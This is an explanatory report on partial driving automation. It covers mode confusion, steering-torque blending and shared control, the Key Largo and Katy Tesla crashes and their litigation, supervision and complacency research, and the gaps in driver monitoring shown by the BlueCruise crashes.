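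The lesson may still have had an effect. No untrained group faced the same obstacle without automatic braking, so the crash rate without training is unknown. The available comparison is with the second experiment, in which 5 of 16 drivers crashed after receiving the two-page manual, but the samples are too small to reveal a moderate benefit. Victor and colleagues suggest that half an hour of faultless automated driving can outweigh what people learned in the classroom, which fits Koopman's stop-sign example.

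Experience with a system may teach drivers who is responsible while also leading them to expect no failures. In the BMW study, seven of the 11 novices but only one of the seven regular users thought that the system was responsible. This difference could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.07), or people who understand such systems may be more inclined to use them.

Mohammad and colleagues found that owners who were both right and confident about their equipment often said they had used it, received clear feedback from the car or had it explained by the dealer. A guided first drive would provide all three. However, the finding is an association based on self-reports, and the survey did not test guided drives.

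### Displays

The Gothenburg researchers tried to fix mode confusion by redesigning the display to show more explicitly what the system could do and what the driver had to do. Each participant used both the original and the redesign. Novakazi and colleagues counted 10 cases of mode confusion with the original and 15 with the redesign. Kim and colleagues counted attempts to switch on Level 3 where it was unavailable, and found 16 with the original and 3 with the redesign. They did not attribute the drop to the redesign, because both versions gave much the same information about availability. With 16 drivers, a few of whom made most of the errors, neither count shows which display was better, but drivers clearly still confused the modes with the redesign.

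*Multimodal interface and reliability displays* (Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues, 2023) used a simulator to compare a basic visual display with one that used several senses to indicate the limits of the automation. The richer display improved drivers' awareness of the mode and their attention, though the effects depended on the situation. It also raised their trust, which is welcome if they had trusted the automation too little, but in the Volvo experiments the drivers who crashed were those with high trust. If a display indicates most limits correctly, drivers could come to assume that the automation can cope whenever the display gives no warning.

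The driver's expectations also depend on what the display shows. Many cars draw the vehicles and people that their sensors have detected. If an obstacle is missing from the screen, the driver has good reason not to expect the car to avoid it, but a driver who sees it there may wrongly assume that the car will. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, so a picture of detected objects would have included her while the car continued towards her. A display of the planned path would have been more useful, because it would have shown that the car was going to continue straight ahead without slowing. Reading either display takes time, and a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 30 metres during a one-second glance at the dashboard.

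### Consistent behaviour across models

Drivers also carry habits from one car to another. *Considering human/machine interactions* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf) describes someone who rents or borrows a car with fewer features than their own. Even after learning the differences, the driver may, out of habit, leave a task to automation that the car doesn't have. In Gothenburg, Novakazi and colleagues traced 12 inappropriate actions to assumptions that drivers had brought from other cars.

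Standardisation would help most where drivers already share an expectation. Most owners of all four makes in the IIHS survey believed that lane centring stays on while they steer, so a rule requiring this would make the majority's belief correct without any training. In other cases, drivers have no common expectation. Two of the Gothenburg drivers expected Level 3 to hand back to Level 2, whereas respondents to an online survey that Kim and colleagues cite preferred a return to manual driving. Neither Mueller and colleagues nor the Gothenburg researchers tested a common design, so its effect on errors remains an inference.

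Koopman argues for a different kind of consistency, within a single feature. A driver can allow for a clear limit, such as a system that never responds to traffic lights, but can do little with a warning that the system may not detect all of them. On this view, a car that stops for most red lights may be more dangerous than one that stops for none. Manufacturers are unlikely to welcome this conclusion, because a system being developed to stop for every red light will go through a stage where it stops for only most of them.

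## Driver and automation commanding the car at once

When drivers notice that the automation is not doing what they expected, they usually steer, brake or accelerate, often while the automation is still issuing commands. The car's response depends on how its hardware and software combine the driver's inputs with the automation's commands.

### When torques add

In most cars a steel column joins the steering wheel to the front wheels, and the lane-centring motor turns the same mechanism. The driver's torque (twisting force, in newton metres, Nm) and the motor's therefore add:

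T = T_driver + T_motor

Real cars vary, but suppose for simplicity that at 30 metres per second each newton metre of total steering torque accelerates the car sideways at 1 m/s². To avoid the crate on the motorway, the driver applies 3 Nm to the left. With lane centring off, the car takes √(2 × 2 / 3) = 1.15 seconds to move 2 metres sideways, and travels 35 metres forward. If lane centring is on and its motor applies 2.6 Nm to the right, only 0.4 Nm remains. Moving 2 metres sideways then takes 3.2 seconds and 95 metres, so the car hits the crate even though the driver steered hard enough to miss it with lane centring off.

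The two torques can also point the same way, as in UCA-7. Suppose the camera detects a tar seam as the lane line, and the motor is already applying 2 Nm to the left when the driver adds 3 Nm. The total of 5 Nm moves the car 3.3 metres in 1.15 seconds instead of 2 seconds. If the lanes are 3.6 metres wide, that puts the car almost in the middle of the next lane.

Cancellation can turn into over-correction within a single manoeuvre. When a swerve needs 3 Nm and the motor resists with 2.6 Nm, the driver may push up to 5.6 Nm to compensate. If the motor then switches off and the driver's arms take 0.3 seconds to relax, the full 5.6 Nm acts on the wheels and the car gains 0.8 metres per second more sideways speed than the driver intended.

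### Blending by software

In a steer-by-wire car, which has no column, software can weight the two inputs before it turns the wheels:

command = a × driver + (1 − a) × automation

The driver's share of authority, a, ranges from 0 (fully automatic) to 1 (fully manual). *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) reviews ways of setting a, either as a fixed value or as one that changes during the drive.

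If the system weights both inputs equally (a = 0.5), a driver who turns the steering wheel 20° to the left while the automation commands 16° to the right gets 10 − 8 = 2° to the left. The blended command always lies between the two inputs, but over-correction can still occur because drivers adjust to what the car does. To get the 20° they want, they would have to turn the wheel to 56°. If the software then recognises the obstacle and also commands 20° to the left while the wheel is still at 56°, the result is 28 + 10 = 38°, nearly twice what the driver intended. If it instead gives the driver full authority at that moment, the result is 56°.

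A driver with a mechanical steering column can feel the motor pushing. In a steer-by-wire car, the driver feels only the forces that the designers chose to reproduce at the steering wheel, and may not notice that the software has reduced the steering command.

### Sharing the wheel on purpose

Haptic shared control deliberately uses the torque at the steering wheel. The motor pushes gently towards the path the software has planned, and the driver can go along with it, add to it or overpower it. Its developers wanted to avoid abrupt switches between automatic and manual driving, because a driver who has not been steering needs time to get back into the task. If the driver's hands stay on the wheel, control can pass gradually between driver and software. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which such continuous feedback worked better than switching and reduced drivers' distraction and workload.

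The designer still has to decide how hard the motor may push. A weak motor gives a drowsy driver little help, while a strong one can overpower an alert driver. Adaptive authority allocation is meant to avoid this compromise by adjusting the motor's strength, or the share a, to the circumstances. In one scheme that Wang and colleagues describe, the software sorts situations into three zones. The driver has full control in the safe zone, the automation takes over in the dangerous zone, and a preset rule blends the two in between. Other schemes give the most help when the driver's workload is very low or very high.

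All these schemes depend on estimates of the danger and the driver's intent. If either is wrong, the automation may push hardest against a driver who is acting correctly.

### Thirteen drivers behind a lorry

*Can Shared Control Improve Overtaking Performance?* (2022) describes a trial by the Basque research centre Tecnalia, Centro Ricerche Fiat and two other institutions. Thirteen people drove in a simulator behind a lorry travelling at 70 km/h on a two-way road. The automation could not detect what was ahead of the lorry and did not start overtaking, so the driver had to. On some attempts a car then appeared in the opposite lane, sometimes too close for the driver to finish overtaking.

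Each person drove with two systems for about ten minutes each. The first was an ordinary Level 2 system whose lane centring switched off when the driver applied more than 3 Nm of torque, and stayed off until the driver pressed a button. The second used adaptive haptic shared control. It gradually gave way to the driver if there was enough time and a clear view. If an oncoming car was too close, it steered back towards the right-hand lane with a torque that rose with the risk of collision and could exceed the driver's own. It also resumed steering automatically once the car was back in its lane.

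| Measure | Level 2 | Shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Aborted attempts in which the car left its lane on the way out | Almost 70% | 48% |
| Aborted attempts in which the car overshot its lane on the way back | 8% | 7% |
| Completed overtakes in which the car overshot its lane on the way back | 6 cases (4%) | None |
| Attempts that came within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds of a collision | Almost 20% | About 2% |
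| Near misses, under 0.5 seconds from a collision | 7 | 1 |
| Crashes | 1 | 1 |
| Usability score out of 100 | 76.3 | 80 |

The drop in near misses is promising, but the trial does not establish that sharing the wheel caused it. The shared-control system responded to oncoming cars and the Level 2 system did not, so drivers might have done as well with Level 2 and a separate collision-avoidance function. The researchers also told participants to cover as much distance as possible without an accident, which encourages risky overtaking. Both crashes happened as drivers returned to their lane after passing the lorry too slowly, and extra steering torque could not correct that error.

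The difference in usability could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). On two of the ten questions, participants rated the shared-control system as more cumbersome and as needing more learning.

### Who gives way when danger rises

*Human-Machine Adaptive Shared Control for Safe Automated Driving under Automation Degradation* (Huang, Lv and colleagues, 2021) proposes the opposite rule. It addresses faulty automation, whereas most work on shared control assumes that the automation is more reliable than the driver. The software predicts the car's position half a second ahead. If that position is too close to the edge of the safe area or to another vehicle, the software treats the risk as a sign of degraded automation and lowers the limit on the automation's commands. The driver's input then makes up the difference.

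In one test with a mathematical model as the driver, a car that started at 54 km/h kept its lane even though the automation's steering error grew over a second to 0.3 radians (17°) at the front wheels. The researchers had fitted the model to five people, who each made 20 lane changes in a simulator. The model always had the amount of missing steering as an input and supplied that steering with a lag of 0.2 seconds. The result supports the control mathematics, but people who have stopped paying attention take far longer than 0.2 seconds to respond.

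The two rules conflict because they rest on different assumptions about who is likely to be wrong. Neither helps with the crate on the motorway, which the software cannot recognise. Under the rule from the overtaking trial, the software would not steer away from the crate, and it might resist the driver's steering if a car were in the next lane. Under the rule from Huang and colleagues, the automation's path down the middle of the lane would appear safe, so the automation would keep its authority.

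### Fighting the wheel

Even when both have good information, driver and automation can work against each other. Some researchers model them as players in a game, each choosing the best response to the other. In the non-cooperative version that Wang and colleagues describe, the automation compensates for what it treats as the driver's mistakes, and the driver turns the wheel further to cancel the automation's input. Each gets less effect from the same effort, so both increase their effort. The review also covers experiments by Pick and Cole, who found that drivers' arms stiffen when they hold the wheel against a steady torque. Stiff arms steady the wheel if the motor's torque suddenly stops, but they also resist helpful corrections.

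A driver may also be unable to tell whether they or the automation is steering. The steering wheel transmits both the motor's torque and outside forces, so a tug might come from the automation, a rut or a side wind. In the overtaking system, a dashboard bar showed the automation's share of the steering. This is useful on a quiet road, but a driver who is swerving has no time to read it. The trial did not test whether participants knew if they or the automation was steering at a given moment.

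### What counts as an override

Most cars on sale let the driver's input override the automation, which avoids continuously adjusting how much control each has. For steering, the designer typically sets how much torque the driver must apply, the minimum time they must apply it, and how quickly the motor then fades out.

Suppose a driver who swerves increases the torque on the steering wheel by 10 Nm per second. With a threshold of 3 Nm, the swerve cancels lane centring after 0.3 seconds, but so does a knee that knocks the wheel with 3.5 Nm for 0.1 seconds. If the torque must stay above the threshold for 0.2 seconds, the knock no longer cancels lane centring. The swerve then takes 0.5 seconds to cancel it, and a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 15 metres in that time. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 Nm shortens the delay to 0.35 seconds, but a driver who leans on the wheel while reaching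 for sunglasses could hold 1.5 Nm long enough to cancel lane centring.

The motor then takes time to fade out. In the overtaking trial, the fade lasted 0.3 seconds with the Level 2 system and 0.67 seconds on average with shared control. A slow fade avoids the sudden release that makes the car lurch, but it prolongs the resistance.

Some evidence suggests that accidental cancellation happens on the road. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, cites a letter from NHTSA about Tesla's recall of Autopilot. The agency had counted 20 crashes after the recall, 14 of which involved either a frontal collision or an inadvertent disengagement. The figure combines the two, so it does not show how many drivers had switched off the steering by mistake.

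Designers also have to decide how much of the automation a pedal override should switch off. Pressing the accelerator usually suspends cruise control only until the driver releases the pedal. This is convenient for passing a lorry, and it lets drivers stop unwanted braking. If lane centring stays on in the meantime, the driver controls the speed while the automation steers. This corresponds to the division of roles at Level 1, although the driver switched on a Level 2 feature and may still think of it as Level 2.

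### Key Largo, 2019

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He was on Card Sound Road, an unlit two-lane road. Autopilot's cruise control was limited to 45 mph (72 km/h) on roads of that type. McGee pressed the accelerator, never by more than 20%, and sped up to 62 mph (100 km/h). According to the court order, this overrode the speed restriction while the car continued to steer "as designed".

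Tesla's software displays a message after six seconds of such an override, warning that cruise control will not brake. In McGee's car the message appeared 66 seconds before the crash, long enough for a car to cover 1.3 kilometres even at 45 mph.

McGee then dropped his phone and reached down to find it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign. The car detected the sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but sounded no warning and did not brake. It struck the Tahoe and pushed it into two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

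Autopilot switched itself off and showed a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the impact. At 62 mph, the car was then about 46 metres from the point of impact, and braking at 8 m/s² would have taken 48 metres to stop it. The alert came too late to prevent the collision even if McGee had been looking at the display and had braked instantly. Tesla and the plaintiffs disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled automatic emergency braking.

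Driver error is the simplest explanation for the crash. McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres), or 11 seconds at his speed, and that responding to stop signs was his job. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone had caused the crash, and that no car would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go'". It also cited tests in which none of the most advanced cars of 2019 could have avoided a crash at that speed. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that restricting Autopilot to suitable roads would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have been distracted even without it.

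The plaintiffs argued that the crash was a foreseeable result of Autopilot's design, which they called defective because the system worked on a road for which Tesla had not intended it, did not make McGee pay enough attention, and braked automatically only for objects in the car's lane. The owner's manual limited automated steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the software did not enforce this. In his three months with the car, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", which were suspensions of Autopilot for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot back on.

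The partial override strengthens the plaintiffs' argument in a way that does not depend on better sensors. The 45 mph limit was a safety measure, but a driver could exceed it by holding down the accelerator, and the car then stopped braking but kept steering. Because automated steering keeps the car from drifting, it also removes a cue that might make a distracted driver look up. McGee knew that Autopilot would not stop for signs, but he testified that he expected it to stop for a parked car. A repeated chime while the accelerator suppressed braking would have contradicted that belief. Switching off the steering as well would have made the driver's role clearer, but doing so abruptly could send a distracted driver off the road. Nobody can establish whether either change would have made McGee look up in time.

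### The verdict and the appeal

In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom allowed the claims of defective design and failure to warn to go to trial. She wrote that McGee was not automatically solely responsible because he admitted he was not driving safely, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (quoted in Stempel (2025), *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

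In August 2025, the jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla's share of the compensatory damages came to more than $42 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee was not a defendant.

Tesla asked for judgment in its favour, a new trial or lower damages. In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict and found that the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla then appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, and a coalition led by the US Chamber of Commerce each filed a brief supporting reversal. The coalition argues that the verdict would force manufacturers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.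 The US Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

The percentages are a jury's view of legal responsibility, not an engineering estimate of how much each factor contributed to the crash. They cannot be used to identify a design change that would have prevented it.

### Katy, 2026

In the second case, the driver pressed the accelerator much harder. On 19 June 2026, a 2025 Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (15 July 2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The street ended at a junction where traffic had to turn right, but the car went straight on. It was travelling at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) in a 30 mph zone when it crashed. It was daylight,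 and the road was dry.

These findings may change, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* (Condon, 2026) goes beyond the evidence when it states in its headline that a human was steering. The NTSB has established only that the driver pressed the accelerator. It has not said whether the software was still steering, as it was in Key Largo until shortly before the impact.

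The car could not have made the right turn at that speed, however it was steered. If the turn had a radius of 10 metres, taking it at 31 metres per second would require a sideways acceleration of v²/r = 96 m/s², about ten times what tyres can provide. In a partial override, the driver controls the speed while the automation steers, but the driver's speed determines which paths the automation can follow.

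The evidence so far points more strongly to driver error than it did in Key Largo. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that investigators found searches such as "Tesla FSD too timid" on the driver's phone, and that prosecutors have charged him with manslaughter. He told the police that he had passed out while using the system. If that is true, the car treated a pedal input he did not intend as a command.

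The victim's family has sued the driver and Tesla, alleging that the driver-assistance system was defective (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). In a comment on Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026), a reader, Nkozi Knight, argues that flooring the pedal changes the question of causation, because drivers cannot command full acceleration and then mainly blame the car. Knight would still ask Tesla whether the car had detected the end of the drivable space.

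If it had, the software could in principle have withheld full power. It would have had little time, because at an assumed acceleration of 5 m/s² a car goes from 30 to 70 mph in 3.6 seconds and 80 metres. It would also sometimes withhold power wrongly, for example when a driver needs it to get clear of a level crossing. A limited response, such as cutting power only when the map and cameras both indicate that the road ends, would leave the driver in control in most emergencies. Whether that would have worked in Katy depends on data that the NTSB has not yet published.

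## Why the supervising driver misses failures

The drivers in Key Largo and Katy were pressing the accelerator, but in other crashes the supervising driver does nothing. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars running Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) and killed three people. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) records no braking or steering by the driver or the car before either impact. The NTSB found that both drivers had adequate opportunity to identify and avoid the hazard.

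### The work that automation leaves behind

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which was mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why designers should expect such lapses. She argued that designers tend to regard the operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. This leaves the operator to do the tasks nobody knew how to automate, watch the automation, and take over when it fails.

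People do this remaining work badly for several reasons. One is that vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens, declines over time. Bainbridge cited research by Norman Mackworth, whose participants spent two hours watching a pointer move round a dial in one-second steps and had to report occasional double steps. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

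A person who seldom controls a process by hand also loses skill at it, yet has to take over just when something has gone wrong and the task is harder than usual. If a computer decides faster than a person can and uses more data, the person cannot verify each decision and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Car buyers usually get no training, although Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training because their operators get the least practice.

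*Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) reproduces a 1951 list that engineers long used to divide work between people and machines. The list assigns routine, repetitive tasks to machines, and judgement and improvisation to people. Supervising lane centring fits neither category because it is routine for hours and then requires the driver to improvise within a second or two.

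Mackworth's figures do not apply directly to driving, because a motorway offers more to look at than his dial. But drivers also have distractions that his participants did not, usually including a phone within reach.

### Misuse and complacency

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley defined misuse as relying on automation too much, which includes failing to monitor it. They defined disuse as relying on it too little, as when someone switches off a warning system after too many false alarms. They used abuse to mean designers or managers automating a task without considering the effect on the people who must work with the automation.

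A driver can misuse lane centring in this sense without breaking any rule, by assuming that it will cope, even on a motorway it was built for and with both hands on the wheel. If the design encourages that assumption, it could also count as abuse by the designer in Parasuraman and Riley's terms.

A 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh shows how over-reliance, or complacency, develops. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while automation monitored the engine gauges for faults. For some participants the automation always detected the same share of faults, and for others the share alternated between high and low. After about 20 minutes, participants with the consistent automation noticed about a third of the faults it missed, compared with about four-fifths in the other group. When monitoring the gauges was the only task, people detected the missed faults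 very well with either kind of automation.

Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on having other tasks and on consistent automation. Consistency also makes a system's limits easier to learn, so designers cannot simply make the automation erratic to keep drivers alert.

### How habits change on the road

In field studies, drivers become less engaged as they get used to a system. In a 2021 study, Reagan and colleagues at the IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to 20 drivers for four weeks, and ten of them had a Volvo with lane centring. After a month, these ten were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Once used to lane centring, they were also about 12 times as likely to drive with both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. The exact ratios are uncertain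 because the group had only ten people, but larger studies found effects in the same direction.

Field studies cited by the NTSB found that drivers using Level 2 systems handled phones and built-in screens more than in manual driving, and that both their average and their longest glances away from the road were longer. Later systems that steered for longer without interruption led to considerably more of this behaviour than earlier systems from the same manufacturer. This is the closest field evidence for Bainbridge's prediction that better automation makes people supervise it less well.

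The comparison with manual driving is weaker if people switch the automation on when the road is quiet, as they may, because they would look away more on a quiet road anyway. The NTSB cites evidence that drivers disengage from the driving task more in situations they consider less risky. This could be sensible if they judged the risk correctly, but a stationary car in a motorway lane is most surprising when traffic has been flowing smoothly.

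### Failures without a warning

In a silent failure, the automation stops coping without alerting the driver. Merat and Louw describe a simulator experiment that they and colleagues published in 2019, in which each participant drove twice and experienced a silent failure each time. The order of the drives varied between participants. In the drive representing Level 2, drivers had to watch the road and read words on overhead signs. In the drive representing Level 3, they also searched for arrows on a screen near the gear lever.

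With the arrows task, significantly more cars left their lane after the failure, and drivers took longer to regain control. Their eyes also moved more erratically, probably because they were checking the road for the car's position and the dashboard to see whether the automation was still on. Some of the delay may therefore have come from working out whether they or the system was steering.

The sign-reading task gave the Level 2 drivers a reason to keep looking up, which ordinary supervising drivers don't have. The experiment may therefore overstate how well a real driver would do at Level 2, but it clearly shows how much a second task worsens performance.

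Some silent failures are also easier to notice than others. All 18 drivers in the BMW trial corrected the car when it drifted, whereas 21 of the 76 drivers in the Volvo experiments hit an obstacle that the car did not respond to.

### The arithmetic of supervision

A simple formula shows why better software can produce worse results. Let f be the number of dangerous errors the automation makes per million kilometres, and c the share of them that the driver catches in time. Then

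crashes from automation errors = f × (1 − c)

Better software can lead to more crashes if drivers become less attentive. Suppose the software makes 10 dangerous errors per million kilometres and drivers catch 99% of them, which leaves 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 crashes per million kilometres. If an update cuts the errors to 1 but drivers relax and catch only 80%, the crash rate doubles to 1 × 0.20 = 0.2.

These numbers are illustrative. The break-even condition, however, holds for any values. An update that changes f₁ to f₂ and c₁ to c₂ reduces crashes only if

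(1 − c₂) / (1 − c₁) < f₁ / f₂

A lower error rate helps only if the share of errors that drivers miss grows by a smaller factor than the error rate falls. In the example, the error rate fell tenfold, so the missed share could rise from 1% to 10% before the benefit disappeared.

| Dangerous errors per million km (f) | Share caught (c) | Crashes per million km |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
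| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |

The result in the last row, where nobody is watching, is no worse than in the first. The danger is greatest in the rows between them, where the software works well enough that drivers stop watching but not well enough to drive safely without them.

Individual drivers learn little about f from experience. Someone who drives 15,000 km a year with the automation on would meet a dangerous error about once in seven years if f is 10, and once in 67 years if f is 1. They notice minor faults instead, such as a wobble in the lane or late braking. An update that removes the minor faults but leaves the dangerous ones would lower c without lowering f, so crashes would increase.

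The driver's success also depends on the kind of error, so a more accurate version adds up the kinds:

crashes = f₁(1 − c₁) + f₂(1 − c₂) + …

Suppose that 9 of every 10 dangerous errors are drifts and the tenth is an ignored obstacle. If drivers catch 99% of the drifts and 72% of the ignored obstacles, the latter being the rate in the Volvo experiments, then every 10 errors lead on average to 0.09 crashes from drifts and 0.28 from obstacles. Ignored obstacles are a tenth of the errors but cause about three-quarters of the crashes, which an average value of c would not show.

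Nobody has published a reliable value of c for a car on sale. Crash records contain the errors that drivers missed, but most of the errors they caught are not publicly recorded. Experiments measure c for only one staged failure at a time, and imprecisely, since even 18 catches out of 18 are compatible with a true catch rate of 85%. The 1993 experiment and the comparison of older and newer systems suggest that c falls as automation becomes more dependable, but neither measured how fast. It is unknown whether any real update has crossed the break-even point.

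The formula also leaves out the crashes that automation prevents. A system that brakes for a queue while the driver is daydreaming may prevent more deaths than its errors cause. Determining whether it does requires crash data for all driving, which are themselves hard to interpret.

### What driver monitoring can measure

Manufacturers try to keep c high by monitoring the driver. The oldest method measures torque on the steering column. In the version of BlueCruise that requires hands on the wheel, the first warning comes after 15 seconds without torque. A car at 30 metres per second travels 450 metres in that time.

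Torque on the steering wheel does not prove that the driver is paying attention, because it may come from a weight or from the hand of an inattentive driver. Fortune (2022) reported that in many of the Autopilot crashes NHTSA examined, drivers had their hands on the wheel as Tesla required but still did not act. Where video was available, it showed that drivers should have seen the emergency vehicles an average of eight seconds before hitting them.

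Cameras that track the head and eyes provide more direct evidence, but they record where a driver is looking, not what the driver has understood. Koopman lists ways to get around them, such as wearing sunglasses or holding a phone above the steering wheel. Ford designed its camera system to detect distraction but not drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate Ford feature infers drowsiness from variations in steering, so it works only when the driver is steering.

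Once a system classifies the driver as inattentive, it can respond in stages. In the 2022 Mach-E, the first alert comes after five seconds of looking away from the road. If the driver was looking at the instrument panel, this alert is only visual, and a chime follows three seconds later. A continuous sound and a vibration come next. If the driver still does not look up, the car brakes to 10 km/h, or to a stop if it cannot detect the lane lines. Other systems also lock an inattentive driver out of the automation for a time.

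Koopman argues that monitoring has to become attention management, which would actively help the driver stay alert and make the car drive more cautiously until the driver is alert. One way to keep drivers alert is to leave them part of the steering. The NTSB cites work by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura in which shared steering made lane centring less precise but kept drivers more engaged. In the formula, this means accepting more small errors in exchange for a higher c.

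Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, proposes that drivers will feel responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. This is a proposition offered for debate with a doctoral thesis, not an experimental result. Carmakers would struggle to sell a comfort feature that worked by making drivers uneasy. Suryana's simulator work supports the narrower claim that data on a driver's behaviour alone cannot show where responsibility lies.

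### San Antonio and Philadelphia

The BlueCruise crashes exposed gaps in camera monitoring. On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) on a lit, dry motorway in San Antonio, Texas, when the car ahead quickly changed lanes and revealed a Honda stopped in the lane.

The monitoring camera recorded the driver's gaze. In the last five seconds he looked at the central screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The car travelled about 167 metres in those five seconds, and he looked at the road for only one of them. In the last 30 seconds he looked away for between 14 and 20 seconds in total.

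The system classified the driver as attentive because any look at the road lasting at least 0.2 seconds restarted the five-second timer. In principle, a driver could alternate indefinitely between looking away for 4.9 seconds and glancing back for 0.2, spending 96% of the time looking elsewhere without triggering an alert.

The driver's attention was also more important because of a limit Ford designed into its adaptive cruise control. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), the system does not slow for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving, and it does not alert the driver. Ford chose this to keep the car from braking for signs and bridges, since false detections are more likely at long range. The owner's manual warned that the system was not for avoiding collisions, but did not mention this limit.

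The Philadelphia crash happened eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., in roadworks with a 45 mph (72 km/h) limit. The Mach-E hit two stopped cars at 72 mph (116 km/h). Its camera recorded the driver's gaze as directed at the windscreen for the last five seconds before impact. A single image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel.

Investigators seated another person in the same position in a similar car, with a phone at the top of the wheel. Whenever this person looked at the phone, the system recorded them as looking at the road. The camera is on the steering column facing the driver, so it cannot detect what is between the wheel and the windscreen.

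The Philadelphia driver had also been drinking. The NTSB named impairment, probable phone use and over-reliance on BlueCruise in the probable cause, and speeding as a contributing factor. The crash is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary supervision than the San Antonio crash, where the NTSB ruled out intoxication of the Ford driver. But it is relevant to another kind of misuse. Koopman describes an apparent trend of people buying such systems to get home after drinking.

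The NTSB compared Ford's monitoring with the requirements of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety.

| | Ford cars in the two crashes | Euro NCAP requirement for top ratings |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected at 10 seconds in total within 30 seconds |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
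| Phone held on the upper part of the wheel | Not detected | Detected |

A system that met the European requirements should have warned the San Antonio driver about his repeated glances, but that might not have saved the Honda's driver. The Ford had already alerted its own driver 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and he was looking at the screen again within three seconds of the second alert. When a driver looks away again so soon after an alert, slowing the car or withdrawing the automation may help more than another alert.

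Automatic braking that works regardless of the driver would also help. The NTSB calculated that a car doing 74 mph that began braking hard 146 feet (45 metres) before the obstacle would hit it at about 39 mph (63 km/h). According to a study the NTSB cites, this reduction in speed cuts the probability of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%. A recently issued federal standard on emergency braking covers situations like these two.

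In March 2026 the NTSB asked Ford to make its driver monitoring respond to accumulated short glances and to phones in the line of sight, and asked NHTSA to require this of every new car with Level 2 capability. The NTSB cannot force Ford or NHTSA to comply. NHTSA's defects office opened its own investigation of Ford's BlueCruise system, according to WardsAuto.

Ford has continued to extend BlueCruise. The latest version, 1.4, allows hands-free towing (Dnistran, *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*). A planned second generation will handle merges and interchanges from on-ramp to off-ramp, still under the driver's supervision (Levin, *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else*). Drivers will get used to a more capable system, so the quality of the monitoring will matter more.

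### Rules and ratings

Europe regulates supervision more closely than the United States does. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems in countries that approve cars under UN rules, including EU countries. It requires the system to monitor the driver's engagement, escalate its warnings if the driver is not engaged, and stop the car if the driver does not respond. Later amendments allow the system to begin manoeuvres by itself. Since July 2026, the EU has also required a camera-based distraction warning in all new cars, with or without Level 2 automation.

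European regulators are now assessing more capable software. The Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's FSD (Supervised) in spring 2026 and began seeking EU-wide clearance, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*. Sweden's transport agency said it would examine the data behind Tesla's headline safety figures before deciding.

The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring. NHTSA presented early research results in November 2025 and told the NTSB that it could develop a standard without SAE International, which had shown little interest in taking part.

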